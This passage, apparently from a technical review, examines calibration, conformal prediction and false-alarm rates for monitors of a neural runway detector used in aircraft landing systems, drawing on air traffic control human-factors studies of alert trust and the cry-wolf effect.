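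Results for models that analyse satellite images are less reassuring. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) lists how much each correction changes the ECE, apparently compared with the same model without it. Under the strongest shift, temperature scaling made the ECE worse by 0.013 to 0.058 for four of the five models (Panopticon, DOFA-Base, OLMo-Tiny and Clay v1.5), but not for OLMo-Base. With DOFA-Base, it lowered the ECE by 0.017 under the mildest shift and did the most harm under the strongest. Ensembles lowered the ECE of all five models under the strongest shift, by 0.007 to 0.182. This agrees with the older finding, but an ensemble of five detectors would need roughly five times the computing on board.

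Detectors have the same problem. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested detectors that locate objects in three dimensions in road scenes. When the researchers corrupted the sensor data, calibration corrections fitted after training lost most of their benefit. Calibrators that also used an estimate of data density did better. They also improved the calibration of class scores when the researchers trained and calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, a change similar to moving an aviation system to a new airport. The geometry of objects changes less from city to city, and the calibration of their estimated positions worsened less.

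Images can change visibly with little effect on a model's calibration. In *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025), researchers changed the brightness of 1,000 photographs by up to 50% in either direction. A measure of how accuracy depends on stated probability barely changed for either of two classifiers. Another measure, which also reacts to how often each probability occurs, changed so much that which classifier scored better depended on the brightness level. A monitor that tracks only the distribution of a model's scores could therefore report a shift even when each score still corresponds to about the same accuracy.

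### Runway corners in fog

*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, a study led by Airbus researchers, provides the most direct aviation evidence, in the form of spreads around runway corners. It uses more than a million real images from cameras on landing aircraft, starting about 6,000 metres from the runway and covering day, dusk, dawn and night. The researchers reserved 5% of the images for calibration.

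On test images from the same dataset, the stated regions contained the true corners about as often as they should, for both small and large runway images. The study shows this in plots but gives no error figures for landing. Valentin and colleagues also report well-calibrated spreads for their landing network.

The aircraft position estimate was less well calibrated than the runway corner estimates it was computed from. The software converts the spreads around the corners into a spread around the position using a locally linear approximation of the geometry. This approximation becomes inaccurate at long range, where the runway covers few pixels and a small image error becomes a large position error. Small errors in the camera's assumed alignment add uncertainty that the corner spreads don't include. An alert based on position error would therefore need its own calibration test, even if the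 corners had passed theirs.

The researchers then ran the system on a landing in fog at Charlotte, in conditions that differed from the training data. The detector failed in several frames, and the stated spreads did not consistently reflect the failures. The researchers tested only one such landing and gave no count of the failures, so the study provides no failure rate for fog. The result shows that calibration on about 50,000 real images can fail to hold in an ordinary weather condition.

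The failure matters even if no operator sees the uncertainty estimate. The landing system passes its position estimate to a filter that weights each navigation source by its reported uncertainty. Suppose the camera's reported spread is 5 metres and another source's is 10. Weighting by the inverse of the squared spreads gives the camera 80% of the weight. If the camera is 50 metres off and the other source is right, the combined position is 40 metres off. The researchers warn of this overweighting and call for additional ways to detect unfamiliar conditions.

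### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction relies on a theorem instead of assuming that a spread is calibrated. Dario and colleagues list it among the uncertainty-based methods for monitoring. The developer starts with a trained model and n labelled calibration examples that the model did not see in training. For each example, the developer computes a nonconformity score, which measures how wrong the model was. For the left edge of a runway box, the score can be how many pixels the true edge lies outside the predicted one. The developer then picks an accepted miss rate α, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, takes the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, and moves the left edge of every new box outwards by that amount.

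With 99 calibration examples and α = 10%, the margin is the 90th smallest score. If the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, whatever the model and the distribution of its errors.

A box has four edges, and all of them have to be right. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, therefore allow each edge a miss rate of α/4. For a new image, the guarantee is:

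P(the enlarged box contains the whole true box) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds if the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this condition.

Zouzou and colleagues fine-tuned two detectors on 11,546 synthetic runway images and drew their test data from a set of 2,315 real and synthetic ones. With α = 30%, the enlarged boxes should have contained the whole runway in 70% of cases. They did so in 73.9% to 77.1%, depending on the detector and margin type. The researchers attribute the excess to splitting α cautiously across the four edges. The average margin was 7 to 12 pixels per edge.

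The boxes are enlarged because the next stage of the landing software crops the image to the box and needs all four corners of the runway inside it. Before enlargement, the detectors scored above 96% on the usual measure of average precision, but about 1% on a stricter version that also requires the box to contain the whole runway. Enlargement raised the stricter score to between 53% and 57%.

A box that cuts off part of the runway a quarter of the time is still far too unreliable for a landing system, and a stricter target requires more data. For a miss rate of 0.1%, each of the box's four edges can miss at most 0.025% of the time, and the formula gives a finite margin only with at least 3,999 calibration images, which is more than the whole test set in this study.

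The guarantee is also little help in deciding when to alert. When Zouzou and colleagues add a fixed number of pixels, every frame gets the same margin, so the margin can't distinguish good frames from bad ones. In their other version, the margin grows in proportion to the size of the predicted box and mostly reflects distance. To get an alert signal, a developer has to start from a score that varies with the image, such as the error divided by a predicted spread. The researchers suggest combining conformal prediction with ensembles. Because the scores compare predicted boxes with the true boxes that match them, the guarantee appears not to cover a runway that the detector misses entirely.

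### How haze, a new airport and successive frames break the guarantee

Zouzou and colleagues note that the guarantee relies on calibration data that match the conditions in use. Suppose a margin of 10 pixels covers 90% of frames in clear weather. If the detector's errors exceed 10 pixels in 40% of hazy frames, coverage in haze is only 60%, but the software still reports 90%.

A 90% coverage guarantee can also hold when coverage in haze is poor, because the 90% is an average over all the conditions that the calibration data represent. If a tenth of the frames are hazy, and the boxes cover the runway in 45% of those frames and 95% of the rest, the average is exactly 90%, but coverage for a crew on a hazy approach is only 45%.

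Images of the same runway resemble one another, so a calibration set of 1,000 images from ten airports provides less information about an eleventh airport than its size suggests. An image from the eleventh airport can't be treated as another draw from the same pool. At best, the airport itself is exchangeable with the other ten. In that case, if the developer takes one random image from each of the ten and uses the largest score as the margin, the guarantee for a random image of the new runway is 10 in 11, or 91%, and more images of the same ten runways can't raise that figure.

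The 900 frames of the example approach share a runway, a camera and lighting. With 90% coverage, the box would miss part of the runway in an average of 90 frames per approach. These misses could be scattered through every approach or fill one approach in ten from start to finish. The guarantee for a single frame allows both, but only the second would leave a crew without a usable box for 90 seconds.

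### What it takes to repair calibration

Developers can recalibrate for the new conditions. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it needs far fewer labelled images than training does, but those images must come from the new conditions. A developer could fit one temperature for clear air and another for haze, but the software would then need a reliable way to recognise haze in flight.

Some corrections adjust to each input and need no new labels. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one for CLIP, a model that links images with text. The method adjusts the confidence of a version of CLIP adapted to a particular task, using the difference between that version's logits and the original model's. This improved calibration across 11 datasets and five ways of adapting the model, including on classes absent from the adaptation data. The method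 requires a broadly trained original model for comparison, which a small runway detector may not have, and better average calibration does not guarantee better calibration in any particular condition.

Weighted conformal prediction gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new conditions. Each example's weight is the ratio of how common such an input is in service to how common it is in the calibration set. Estimating this ratio requires images from the new conditions, but they don't need labels. The method assumes that a given kind of image still produces the same distribution of errors, and it can't help with conditions missing from the calibration set. If 10 of 1,000 calibration images are hazy but half the images in service are, those 10 images carry half the total weight, and the margin depends heavily on them.

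Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeability and learns from its misses. After each prediction, it updates the miss rate αₜ that it uses to set the margin:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast αₜ changes. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.009 and widens later intervals, while a hit raises it by 0.001. Over a long run, the miss rate settles near 10% even if conditions change. This guarantee doesn't apply to the next frame alone, and each update requires the true value.

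During the approach, the runway detector has no correct answer to compare its predictions with. After landing, engineers could use an accurate record of the aircraft's position to work out where the runway should have appeared in each frame, but a correction from yesterday's clear approach doesn't help in today's fog. Air traffic predictors can be checked sooner, because surveillance shows within minutes where an aircraft went. The arrival-time model that Förster and Fricke trained on August traffic had become far too confident by December, and each landing in between provided an actual arrival time to check it against. Regular updates could have kept up with that gradual drift, though they would still lag behind a sudden change such as a runway closure.

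## Why most alerts about rare hazards are false

Even a monitor that performs as well in service as it did in testing can produce mostly false alerts, because the share of alerts that are true depends on how common the condition is. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it follows from three numbers:

- The base rate b is the share of all cases in which the condition is present.
- The hit rate h is the share of those cases in which the monitor raises an alert.
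- The false-alarm rate f is the share of cases without the condition in which the monitor raises an alert anyway.

Out of N frames, the detector gets bN wrong, and the monitor rejects hbN of these. The detector gets the other (1 − b)N right, and the monitor rejects f(1 − b)N of these. Dividing the justified rejections by all rejections gives Bayes' rule for an alert:

PPV = hb / (hb + f(1 − b))

The monitor on internal values that Dario and colleagues tested has a hit rate of 19.8% and a false-alarm rate of 8.3%. The false-alarm rate is not the share of alerts that are false. The table gives the results for 100,000 frames, treating each rejected frame as an alert. The top row follows from the published figures. The other rows are calculated by assuming the same two rates for a more reliable detector.

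| Detector's error rate | Wrong frames rejected | Correct frames rejected | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.2% | 4,000 | 6,600 | 38% |
| 1% | 198 | 8,188 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 8,262 | 0.24% |

The detector is about 200 times more reliable in the bottom row than in the top row, but the share of its alerts that are true falls from 38% to nearly zero. The number of false rejections barely changes, because most frames were already correct in the top row.

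The same rule is simpler in terms of odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = b / (1 − b) × h / f

For this monitor, h / f is 2.4, so an alert multiplies the odds of an error by 2.4 whatever the base rate. At an error rate of 1%, the monitor would be little use to a pilot, because an alert raises the probability of an error only to 2.4% and the absence of an alert lowers it only to 0.88%.

*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) applied this reasoning to alarms for car drivers. By then, engineers had cheap, reliable radars and accurate algorithms for detecting particular types of crash, such as rear-end collisions. Parasuraman and colleagues argued that good detection was not enough, because what matters to the driver is the posterior probability of a collision given an alarm (the PPV). Collisions are so rare that the PPV can be quite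 low even when the detection rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low. For example, suppose 1 situation in 10,000 is dangerous. If a system detects 99.9% of dangerous situations and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of safe ones, only 9% of its alarms are true.

### Which number to improve

The next table shows how the PPV of the monitor on internal values would change if developers improved its hit rate, its false-alarm rate or both.

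| Monitor | PPV at 20.2% errors | PPV at 1% errors | PPV at 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 38% | 2.4% | 0.24% |
| Rejects every wrong frame | 75% | 11% | 1.2% |
| Rejects a tenth as many correct frames | 86% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Both improvements | 97% | 55% | 11% |

Raising the measured hit rate from about 20% to 100% would multiply the odds that an alert is true by only five. Lowering the false-alarm rate can raise those odds without limit, so it matters more when errors are rare. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate has to fall to hb / (1 − b), where h is the hit rate and b is the error rate. At the measured hit rate, that is 0.2% for an error rate of 1%, and 0.02%, or 1 correct frame in 5,000, for an error rate of 0.1%. The monitor currently rejects 1 correct frame in 12. Demonstrating a false-alarm rate below 0.02% with 95% confidence would take about 15,000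 independent correct frames with no false rejections.

Changing the threshold alone may not help, because a stricter threshold usually lowers the hit rate along with the false-alarm rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) rises only if the false-alarm rate falls proportionally more than the hit rate.

The PPV also rises if the detector gets worse, so it is a poor target on its own. The legitimate ways to raise the base rate are to limit the alert to situations where the detector fails more often, or to change which event the alert reports.

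### Why test sets rich in failures flatter a monitor

Researchers need many errors to measure a hit rate, so they use difficult images or corrupt easy ones. This raises the base rate and therefore the PPV. In the corruption tests by Dario and colleagues, the image monitor rejected every frame under medium defocus blur, strong brightening and heavy noise. Its PPV therefore equaled the detector's error rate under each corruption (42%, 60% and 82% respectively), as it would for an alert that was always on.

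Under strong brightening, the monitor on internal values became less informative, yet its PPV rose from 38% to 68%. It rejected 34% of wrong frames and 25% of correct ones, so h / f fell from 2.4 on clean images to 1.4. The PPV rose because the detector was now wrong on 60% of frames. At an error rate of 1%, the rates measured under brightening would give a PPV of 1.4%, compared with 2.4% for the rates measured on clean images.

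A PPV measured on a test set is therefore a poor guide to the PPV in service. Developers can report the hit rate and false-alarm rate separately, then combine them with the error rate they expect in operation to calculate the PPV. The calculated PPV is only as accurate as that expected error rate, and the hit rate and false-alarm rate may also change with the conditions.

### Frames, approaches and flight hours

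A base rate needs a unit, such as a frame or an approach, because the same errors can give very different rates. If a detector gets 1% of frames wrong and the errors are independent, almost every approach contains at least one, so the base rate per approach is close to 100%. If the same errors fill one approach in a hundred, the base rate per approach is 1%.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per frame or per approach. If the monitor wrongly rejected 8.3% of correct frames, it would reject about 74 frames in an approach without any errors. If those rejections were scattered and a single one were enough to alert the crew, practically every approach would produce an alert. The PPV per approach would then equal the base rate, so the alert would carry no information.

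The approach is usually a better unit than the frame for a function alert, because pilots receive alerts during approaches. Suppose the detector suffers a lasting failure on 1 approach in 1,000, and the system alerts the crew to 90% of these failures and gives a false alert on 1 in 200 of the other approaches. The PPV, the share of alerts that are correct, is then 15%.

The false alerts in this example can look frequent or rare depending on the unit. One false alert per 200 approaches is one per 5 hours of monitoring, since each approach lasts 90 seconds, or one per 400 flight hours if each flight lasts two hours and includes one approach. Flight hours don't divide naturally into cases with and without a failure, so a designer who uses them should count alerts directly and divide true alerts per hour by all alerts per hour. This again shows that 15% of alerts are true.

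The phase of flight matters because it changes the base rate. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* makes the same point about medical tests, where a positive result is more likely to be right for a patient with symptoms than for someone picked at random. During cruise, any alert about the runway detector would be unnecessary because there is no runway to find. During the approach, suppose the detector gets 0.1% of frames wrong in ordinary light and 5% when the sun is low ahead. If the monitor performed as it did on clean images, its PPV would be 0.24% in ordinary light and 11% in low sun. If it performed as it did under strong brightening, its PPV in low sun would be only about 7%.

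Designers can also have the system predict a more common event. *False Alarms and Human-Machine Warning Systems* (Zabyshny and Ragland, 2003) suggests that systems for drivers should predict possible conflicts, which are much more probable than collisions. A larger share of alerts would then be true, but changing the definition would not by itself prevent more collisions. For the runway detector, designers would have to choose a rarer event, because the errors that matter to a crew are the rare ones large enough to put the aircraft's calculated position off the approach path.

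### Conflict and altitude alerts in service

Air traffic controllers in the United States have long received alerts about rare hazards, including conflict alerts and minimum safe altitude warnings, which warn that an aircraft may get too close to terrain or obstacles. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) compared alert records with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings at en-route centres and terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports.

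| Alert | Share with no response from the controller |
|---|---|
| Conflict alert, en route | 62% |
| Conflict alert, terminal | 44% |
| Altitude warning, en route | 91% |
| Altitude warning, terminal | 61% |

*Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gives these same four shares as its estimates of the nuisance rate. The 2007 report's estimates are higher, at 81–87% for conflict alerts and 87–97% for altitude warnings. In about two-thirds of the situations controllers responded to, they had acted before the alert. Adding those cases to the unanswered alerts gives the higher estimates to within a percentage point.

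The alerts' durations also suggest that many were unnecessary. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to resolve a situation after an alert, since the radio exchange alone takes about 11 seconds. In en-route airspace, 31% of conflict alerts ended within 12 seconds. At terminal facilities, 53% of altitude warnings ended within 15 seconds. In these cases, either the controller had already dealt with the situation or it had resolved itself.

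None of the 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 altitude warnings in the larger sample led to an operational error, such as a loss of required separation. Some of them may still have been true, because a successful response to a true alert also ends without an error. An alert that got no response may also have been necessary, since the controller may have overlooked it or another controller may have been in contact with the aircraft.

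Judging alerts by the traffic instead of the controller's response gives a lower share of false alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts and classed 47% as false. An alert about a real conflict that the controller is already resolving counts as true by this measure but as a nuisance in the 2007 report. A developer who quotes a PPV for a new alert therefore has to say which measure the PPV is based on.

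The highest false-alert rate comes from West Africa. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, had three experienced controllers review all 315 short-term conflict alerts from one upper-airspace system between January and November 2023. The controllers judged 313 of them false, or 99.4% (the paper misprints the percentage). In 258 cases, the system had failed to merge radar and satellite-based position reports and treated duplicate tracks as separate aircraft. This repairable fault, rather than the rarity of real conflicts, caused most of the false alerts. But of the 57 alerts that involved two real aircraft, only 2 were true, a positive predictive value of 3.5%.

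In the American data, many alerts involved flights that were planned to be close together. About half the aircraft in en-route conflict alerts were in special categories, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace or training flights with agreed manoeuvres. A system that recognised such flights could exclude them and so raise the base rate among the remaining flights without changing the conflict calculation.

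### When a miss is catastrophic and checking is cheap

A low PPV may still be acceptable. According to Allendoerfer and colleagues, air traffic alerts use a low threshold because a missed conflict costs far more than an unnecessary instruction to a pilot. If a check costs C and prevents an average loss of L when the alert is true, the check is worthwhile when:

PPV > C / L

If the loss is 1,000 times the cost of a check, the PPV only has to exceed 0.1%. The monitor on internal values would exceed this threshold even at a detector error rate of 0.1%. Its PPV would then be 0.24%, and a crew would make about 420 checks for each error found.

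However, L is the average loss over all true alerts, and most detector errors would not cause an accident. If only 1 error in 100 is dangerous, L falls from 1,000 times the cost of a check to 10 times, and the PPV has to exceed 10%. The argument is much stronger for a conflict alert, because nearly every true one involves a situation somebody has to resolve.

The burden of checking alerts also depends on how many there are and when they come. If software merged every ten rejected frames into one alert, the crew would get about seven false alerts per approach. At five seconds each, the checks would take up about 35 of the 90 seconds. The crew would also need time after each check to resume what they were doing.

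If checking is easy, that also weakens the case for the alert. A check prompted by this monitor is only 2.4 times as likely to find an error as a check at a random moment. If comparing the camera's position with satellite navigation takes almost no effort, the crew could do it at fixed points on every approach, or software could do it continuously.

Wickens and colleagues provide the best evidence for tolerating false alerts. They found that facilities with higher rates of false conflict alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true ones, or more losses of separation. But about half of all the alerts were true, far more than 2.4%, and controllers often responded before the alert because they were already watching the traffic. A crew can't anticipate a neural network's errors in the same way.

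Allendoerfer and colleagues cite 11 US accident investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers did not notice a conflict alert or altitude warning, or did not act on it properly. The investigations don't establish that earlier false alerts were to blame, but the system did detect the hazard in these cases, and its low alert threshold did not prevent the accidents.

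## How operators respond to unreliable alerts

Operators who receive mostly false alerts may start to ignore all of them, including the true ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Even where a check takes little effort and a miss could be catastrophic, tolerating false alerts makes sense only if someone still makes the check.

### Compliance and reliance

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to an alerting system, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. For example, a crew complies if it compares the runway detector with satellite navigation whenever an alert sounds, and relies on the alert if it leaves the detector unchecked while the alert is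 silent.

In theory, false alerts make operators less likely to believe the next alert, which should lower compliance, their tendency to respond when an alert sounds. Misses should lower reliance, their tendency to assume all is well when no alert sounds, so operators then spend more time watching the raw data and less on other work. If compliance and reliance were independent, moving the alert threshold would only trade slower responses to alerts against more time spent watching the data.

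Low reliance can be the right response. The monitor on internal values that Dario and colleagues tested misses four out of five of the runway detector's errors, so a crew should not relax much when the monitor gives no alert.

### False alerts and misses in the laboratory

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, tested whether compliance and reliance are independent. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to track a moving target while monitoring a gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge left its safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and its safe range changed every 30 seconds, so each check took some mental arithmetic.

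One group of students had no aid, and each of the other three had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials, and the gauge failed in half of them. The first aid was always right. The second caught all 40 failures but also gave false alerts in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The third never gave a false alert but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect.

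| Measure | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alerts | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time on trials with a true alert (for no aid, the corresponding trials) | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity (d′) in telling failures from normal readings | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Students whose aid gave false alerts took four times as long to respond to a true alert as students with the perfect aid. They were also slower and less accurate than students with no aid. They still responded to 93% of true alerts, and they wrongly accepted 35% of false ones. Dixon and colleagues infer that these students checked the gauge before answering. The cry-wolf effect therefore appeared mainly as delay. Misses did not reduce compliance, since students whose aid missed events responded quickly to every true alert.

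The researchers measured reliance by the tracking error in the seconds before any failure or alert. A student who trusted the aid to report failures would have spent those seconds on the target, so a larger error suggested less reliance. The error averaged 182 with the aid that missed failures and 243 with the aid that gave false alerts, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant. But the students who got false alerts tracked worse than those with the perfect aid even in trials with no failure and no alert, so false alerts seem to have reduced reliance as well as compliance.

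Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. Frequent alerts interrupt the other task, and a false alert may lower trust in the whole aid because it is more noticeable than a miss. Students may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. The researchers doubt this because preparation should have made responses faster, but their design makes it hard to rule out. The aid with false alerts sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start, so a student could be 90% sure of having to read the gauge soon. Looking early therefore made sense even for a student who trusted the aid when it was silent. A crew whose detector rarely raises an alert would not have this reason to look early.

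Eye movements support the finding that false alerts affect both compliance and reliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where participants looked while flying a simulated drone with aids that were 60% reliable. According to Dixon and colleagues, high false-alert rates drew attention towards the raw data and away from the other tasks. However, Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, an FAA-funded guide to controllers' alerts, describe the findings on compliance and reliance as conflicting. They cite a 2017 study in which false alerts were not uniformly worse than misses.

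### Answering only some alerts

Operators who can't check an alert have to decide whether to believe it. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied this choice in 138 students doing a demanding task while alarms went off. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, and each alarm paired a cockpit sound of low, medium or high urgency with a green, yellow or red light. Probability matching means responding to alarms about as often as they are true, so a person who matches responds to about one in four alarms when 25% are true.

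If only a quarter of alarms are true and an operator can't tell which, responding to a random quarter of them is a poor strategy. It catches only a quarter of the real problems and is the right choice in only 62.5% of cases (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while ignoring every alarm would be right in 75%. If a missed problem is serious enough to justify checking, the operator should respond to every alarm. Randomly responding to some alarms and ignoring others is never better than the better of those two policies.

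If the runway detector got 1% of frames wrong, 2.4% of the monitor's alerts would be true, and a crew that matched its response rate to that figure would respond to about 1 alert in 40. The crew would skip nearly all the quick checks that were supposed to make a low PPV acceptable. This extrapolates far below the 25% true-alert rate that Bliss and colleagues used, so real crews might behave differently. For example, the students in the gauge experiment responded to nearly all true alerts and rejected most false ones because they could check the gauge, but they lost time.

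### How reliable an aid has to be

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated the reliability below which people do better without an aid. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes their method. They collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, of people's performance with an imperfect aid and without one. They defined reliability as the share of all cases in which the aid correctly gave an alert or correctly stayed silent. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, though a few comparisons scored 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

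That interval probably makes the estimate look more certain than it is. Statistical significance depends on the number of participants, so a large study can score 1 for a trivial benefit. Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the FAA with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, using the size of each effect instead. They estimated the crossover at 65%, with an interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies, one of them the gauge experiment, found any harm from an aid. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks. Without them, Rein and colleagues could not have estimated a crossover.

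Reliability is also misleading when failures are rare, because it counts every time a system is correctly silent. If the runway detector got 0.1% of frames wrong, the monitor on internal values would be right about 92% of the time, although only 0.24% of its alerts would be true. A monitor that never gave an alert would be right 99.9% of the time. Rein and colleagues had this problem with the FAA's conflict probe, which predicts conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above the confidence interval when they counted a large set of correct silences, and below it when they counted none.

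Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between an aid's PPV and its benefit, although PPV seems a better measure. An aid in one visual search experiment helped considerably even though only 23% of its alerts were true, while an aid in the gauge experiment did harm with 56% of its alerts true. This may be because the people in the search experiment had no other task. No aid in the data had a PPV below 23%, so the analysis doesn't cover PPVs of 2.4% or 0.24%.

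In one of the studies, certified air traffic controllers performed about half a standard deviation better with an aid that was 75% reliable, even though all its errors were false alerts. An aid that was 67% reliable, and whose errors were all misses, made almost no difference.

Both syntheses included only tasks in which people could see all the information the aid used. A pilot can look for the runway but can't inspect the internal values of a neural network. The monitor might help more than the aids in these studies because it adds information. It might also be harder to use because the pilot can't see why it raised an alert.

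### The cry-wolf effect among controllers

The strongest evidence against a cry-wolf effect is the study of en-route conflict alerts, in which controllers at facilities with more false alerts responded no worse to true ones. The journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), adds that these controllers left more alerts unanswered, but it found no evidence that those included true alerts. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58%, apparently between facilities. The researchers concluded that the conflict alert algorithms needed no substantial change.

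Two years earlier, Allendoerfer and colleagues had instead urged the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority, because frequent ones may desensitise controllers and lower their trust in automation. The 2009 study deserves more weight on whether more nuisance alerts lead to worse responses to genuine ones, because it tested this and Allendoerfer and colleagues did not.

However, its test compared only five facilities, which probably also differed in traffic and staff, and could easily have missed a weak effect. Even at the worst facility, about 42% of alerts were true, so the result may not hold for an alert that is nearly always false.

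The 2009 study also suggests that controllers coped because they could see the conflicts for themselves. When a conflict was hard to visualise, they relied more on the alerting system but complied with it less. A pilot alerted to a neural network's uncertainty would be in a similar position to a controller facing such a conflict.

False alerts can also damage trust in other alerts. Diack and colleagues studied the West African system in which almost every conflict alert was false, and they warn of a cry-wolf effect when false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin describe experiments in which operators who saw one signal make errors quickly lost trust in seven others that were perfectly reliable. If a runway detector shares a display or a sound with more important alerts, its false alerts could also slow the crew's response to those.

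### Why controllers may cope better than students

Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin note that controllers keep scanning the traffic and often resolve a problem before an alert appears. When an alert does appear, they already know the traffic situation and can judge the alert quickly. The students had no such knowledge to draw on. For every check, they had to read a difficult gauge and do arithmetic while the target drifted away.

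Training also affects how operators respond. According to *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers learn never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision. They compare it with other tools, draw on their understanding of how it works and tell each other about the unusual cases in which its output needs checking. The students, by contrast, knew what kind of error to expect but had only 20 practice trials to learn how to handle it.

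Controllers can often see what caused a false alert. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin give the example of two aircraft on curved approaches to parallel runways. They fly towards each other for a while, and the software predicts a collision because it doesn't take into account that both will keep turning. A controller who knows the procedure can dismiss this alert and still take the next one seriously. The false alerts in the gauge experiment had no cause that a student could recognise, so each one was evidence that the aid was unreliable.

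A pilot using the runway detector would have some of these advantages. In clear weather the pilot can see the runway, and satellite navigation provides a second check. In fog, when the detector is more likely to fail, the pilot loses the outside view. Pilots also have little chance to learn from experience if an alert rarely appears.

Among the monitors that Dario and colleagues tested, those with the most easily explained alerts were the least informative. A pilot could understand that an image was too bright or that the aircraft was outside the permitted descent path. The monitor on the network's internal values was better at finding errors, but a pilot can't check an alert such as "the network's logits are unusual" against the view outside.

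### Learned aids and alerts about uncertainty

Recent research on British controllers supports the idea that people can work safely with fallible tools. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) finds that their current tools are not always dependable, but that controllers know where the tools fail and how to work around them. It concludes that AI tools need not be perfect to be useful, provided that controllers can learn how far each one can be trusted. The 2026 study of trust reports similar findings about today's tools but also examines how these trust relationships may have to change if AI agents come into use.

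Applying the finding to learned models requires an extra assumption, because the evidence comes from tools that controllers have used for years. One tool in the 2026 study, a conflict detector, uses the clearances controllers have issued, so they can reason about what it does and doesn't take into account. The limits of a neural network may be harder to learn. The network can make different errors on two images that look alike to a pilot, and an update can change which images it handles poorly without any visible change to the display.

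An aid can also provide an uncertainty estimate with each answer. McCarley (2020) gave participants a detection task and an aid that offered a yes-or-no judgement with an estimate of its certainty. The aid was quite sensitive (d′ = 3), which corresponds to being right about 93% of the time if it favours neither answer. Participants still used it poorly. Their performance with the aid was close to that of the least efficient strategy McCarley modelled for combining two judgements, and much less efficient than that of two people working together. People may therefore not give an aid's answers the right weight even when it provides a certainty estimate.

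Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin propose that a hazard alert on a controller's display could show how likely a predicted loss of separation is, and suggest that this might increase trust. None of the experiments described above tested a function alert that warns operators when a model's output is uncertain.

Their results therefore can't show what share of such alerts a crew would act on, or how false alerts would affect the crew's trust. Repeated false alerts could make pilots distrust the monitor and keep using the detector after it has failed, or distrust the detector and stop using it when it works.

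How a crew would interpret silence is just as uncertain. In the gauge experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show whether the student had been right, so students with the aid that missed failures could see what it had missed. They caught 95% of the failures it missed. A crew would seldom get such feedback, because most detector errors on an approach do no harm and nobody notices them. After a hundred uneventful approaches, pilots might treat a silent monitor as proof that the detector is right.

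## Setting the threshold and the permitted alert rate

A monitor's threshold affects both how often it gives false alerts and how confident crews can be that nothing is wrong when it gives no alert. A designer can derive the threshold from the consequences of false and missed alerts, the number of false alerts that crews will tolerate, or the largest safe position error.

### Weighing a miss against a false alert

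Suppose that a monitor gives a probability p that the runway detector is wrong. Silence leads to a miss with probability p, at a cost C_miss. An alert is false with probability 1 − p, at a cost C_false. If a true alert costs nothing, alerting is cheaper on average when p × C_miss exceeds (1 − p) × C_false, which is the same as:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

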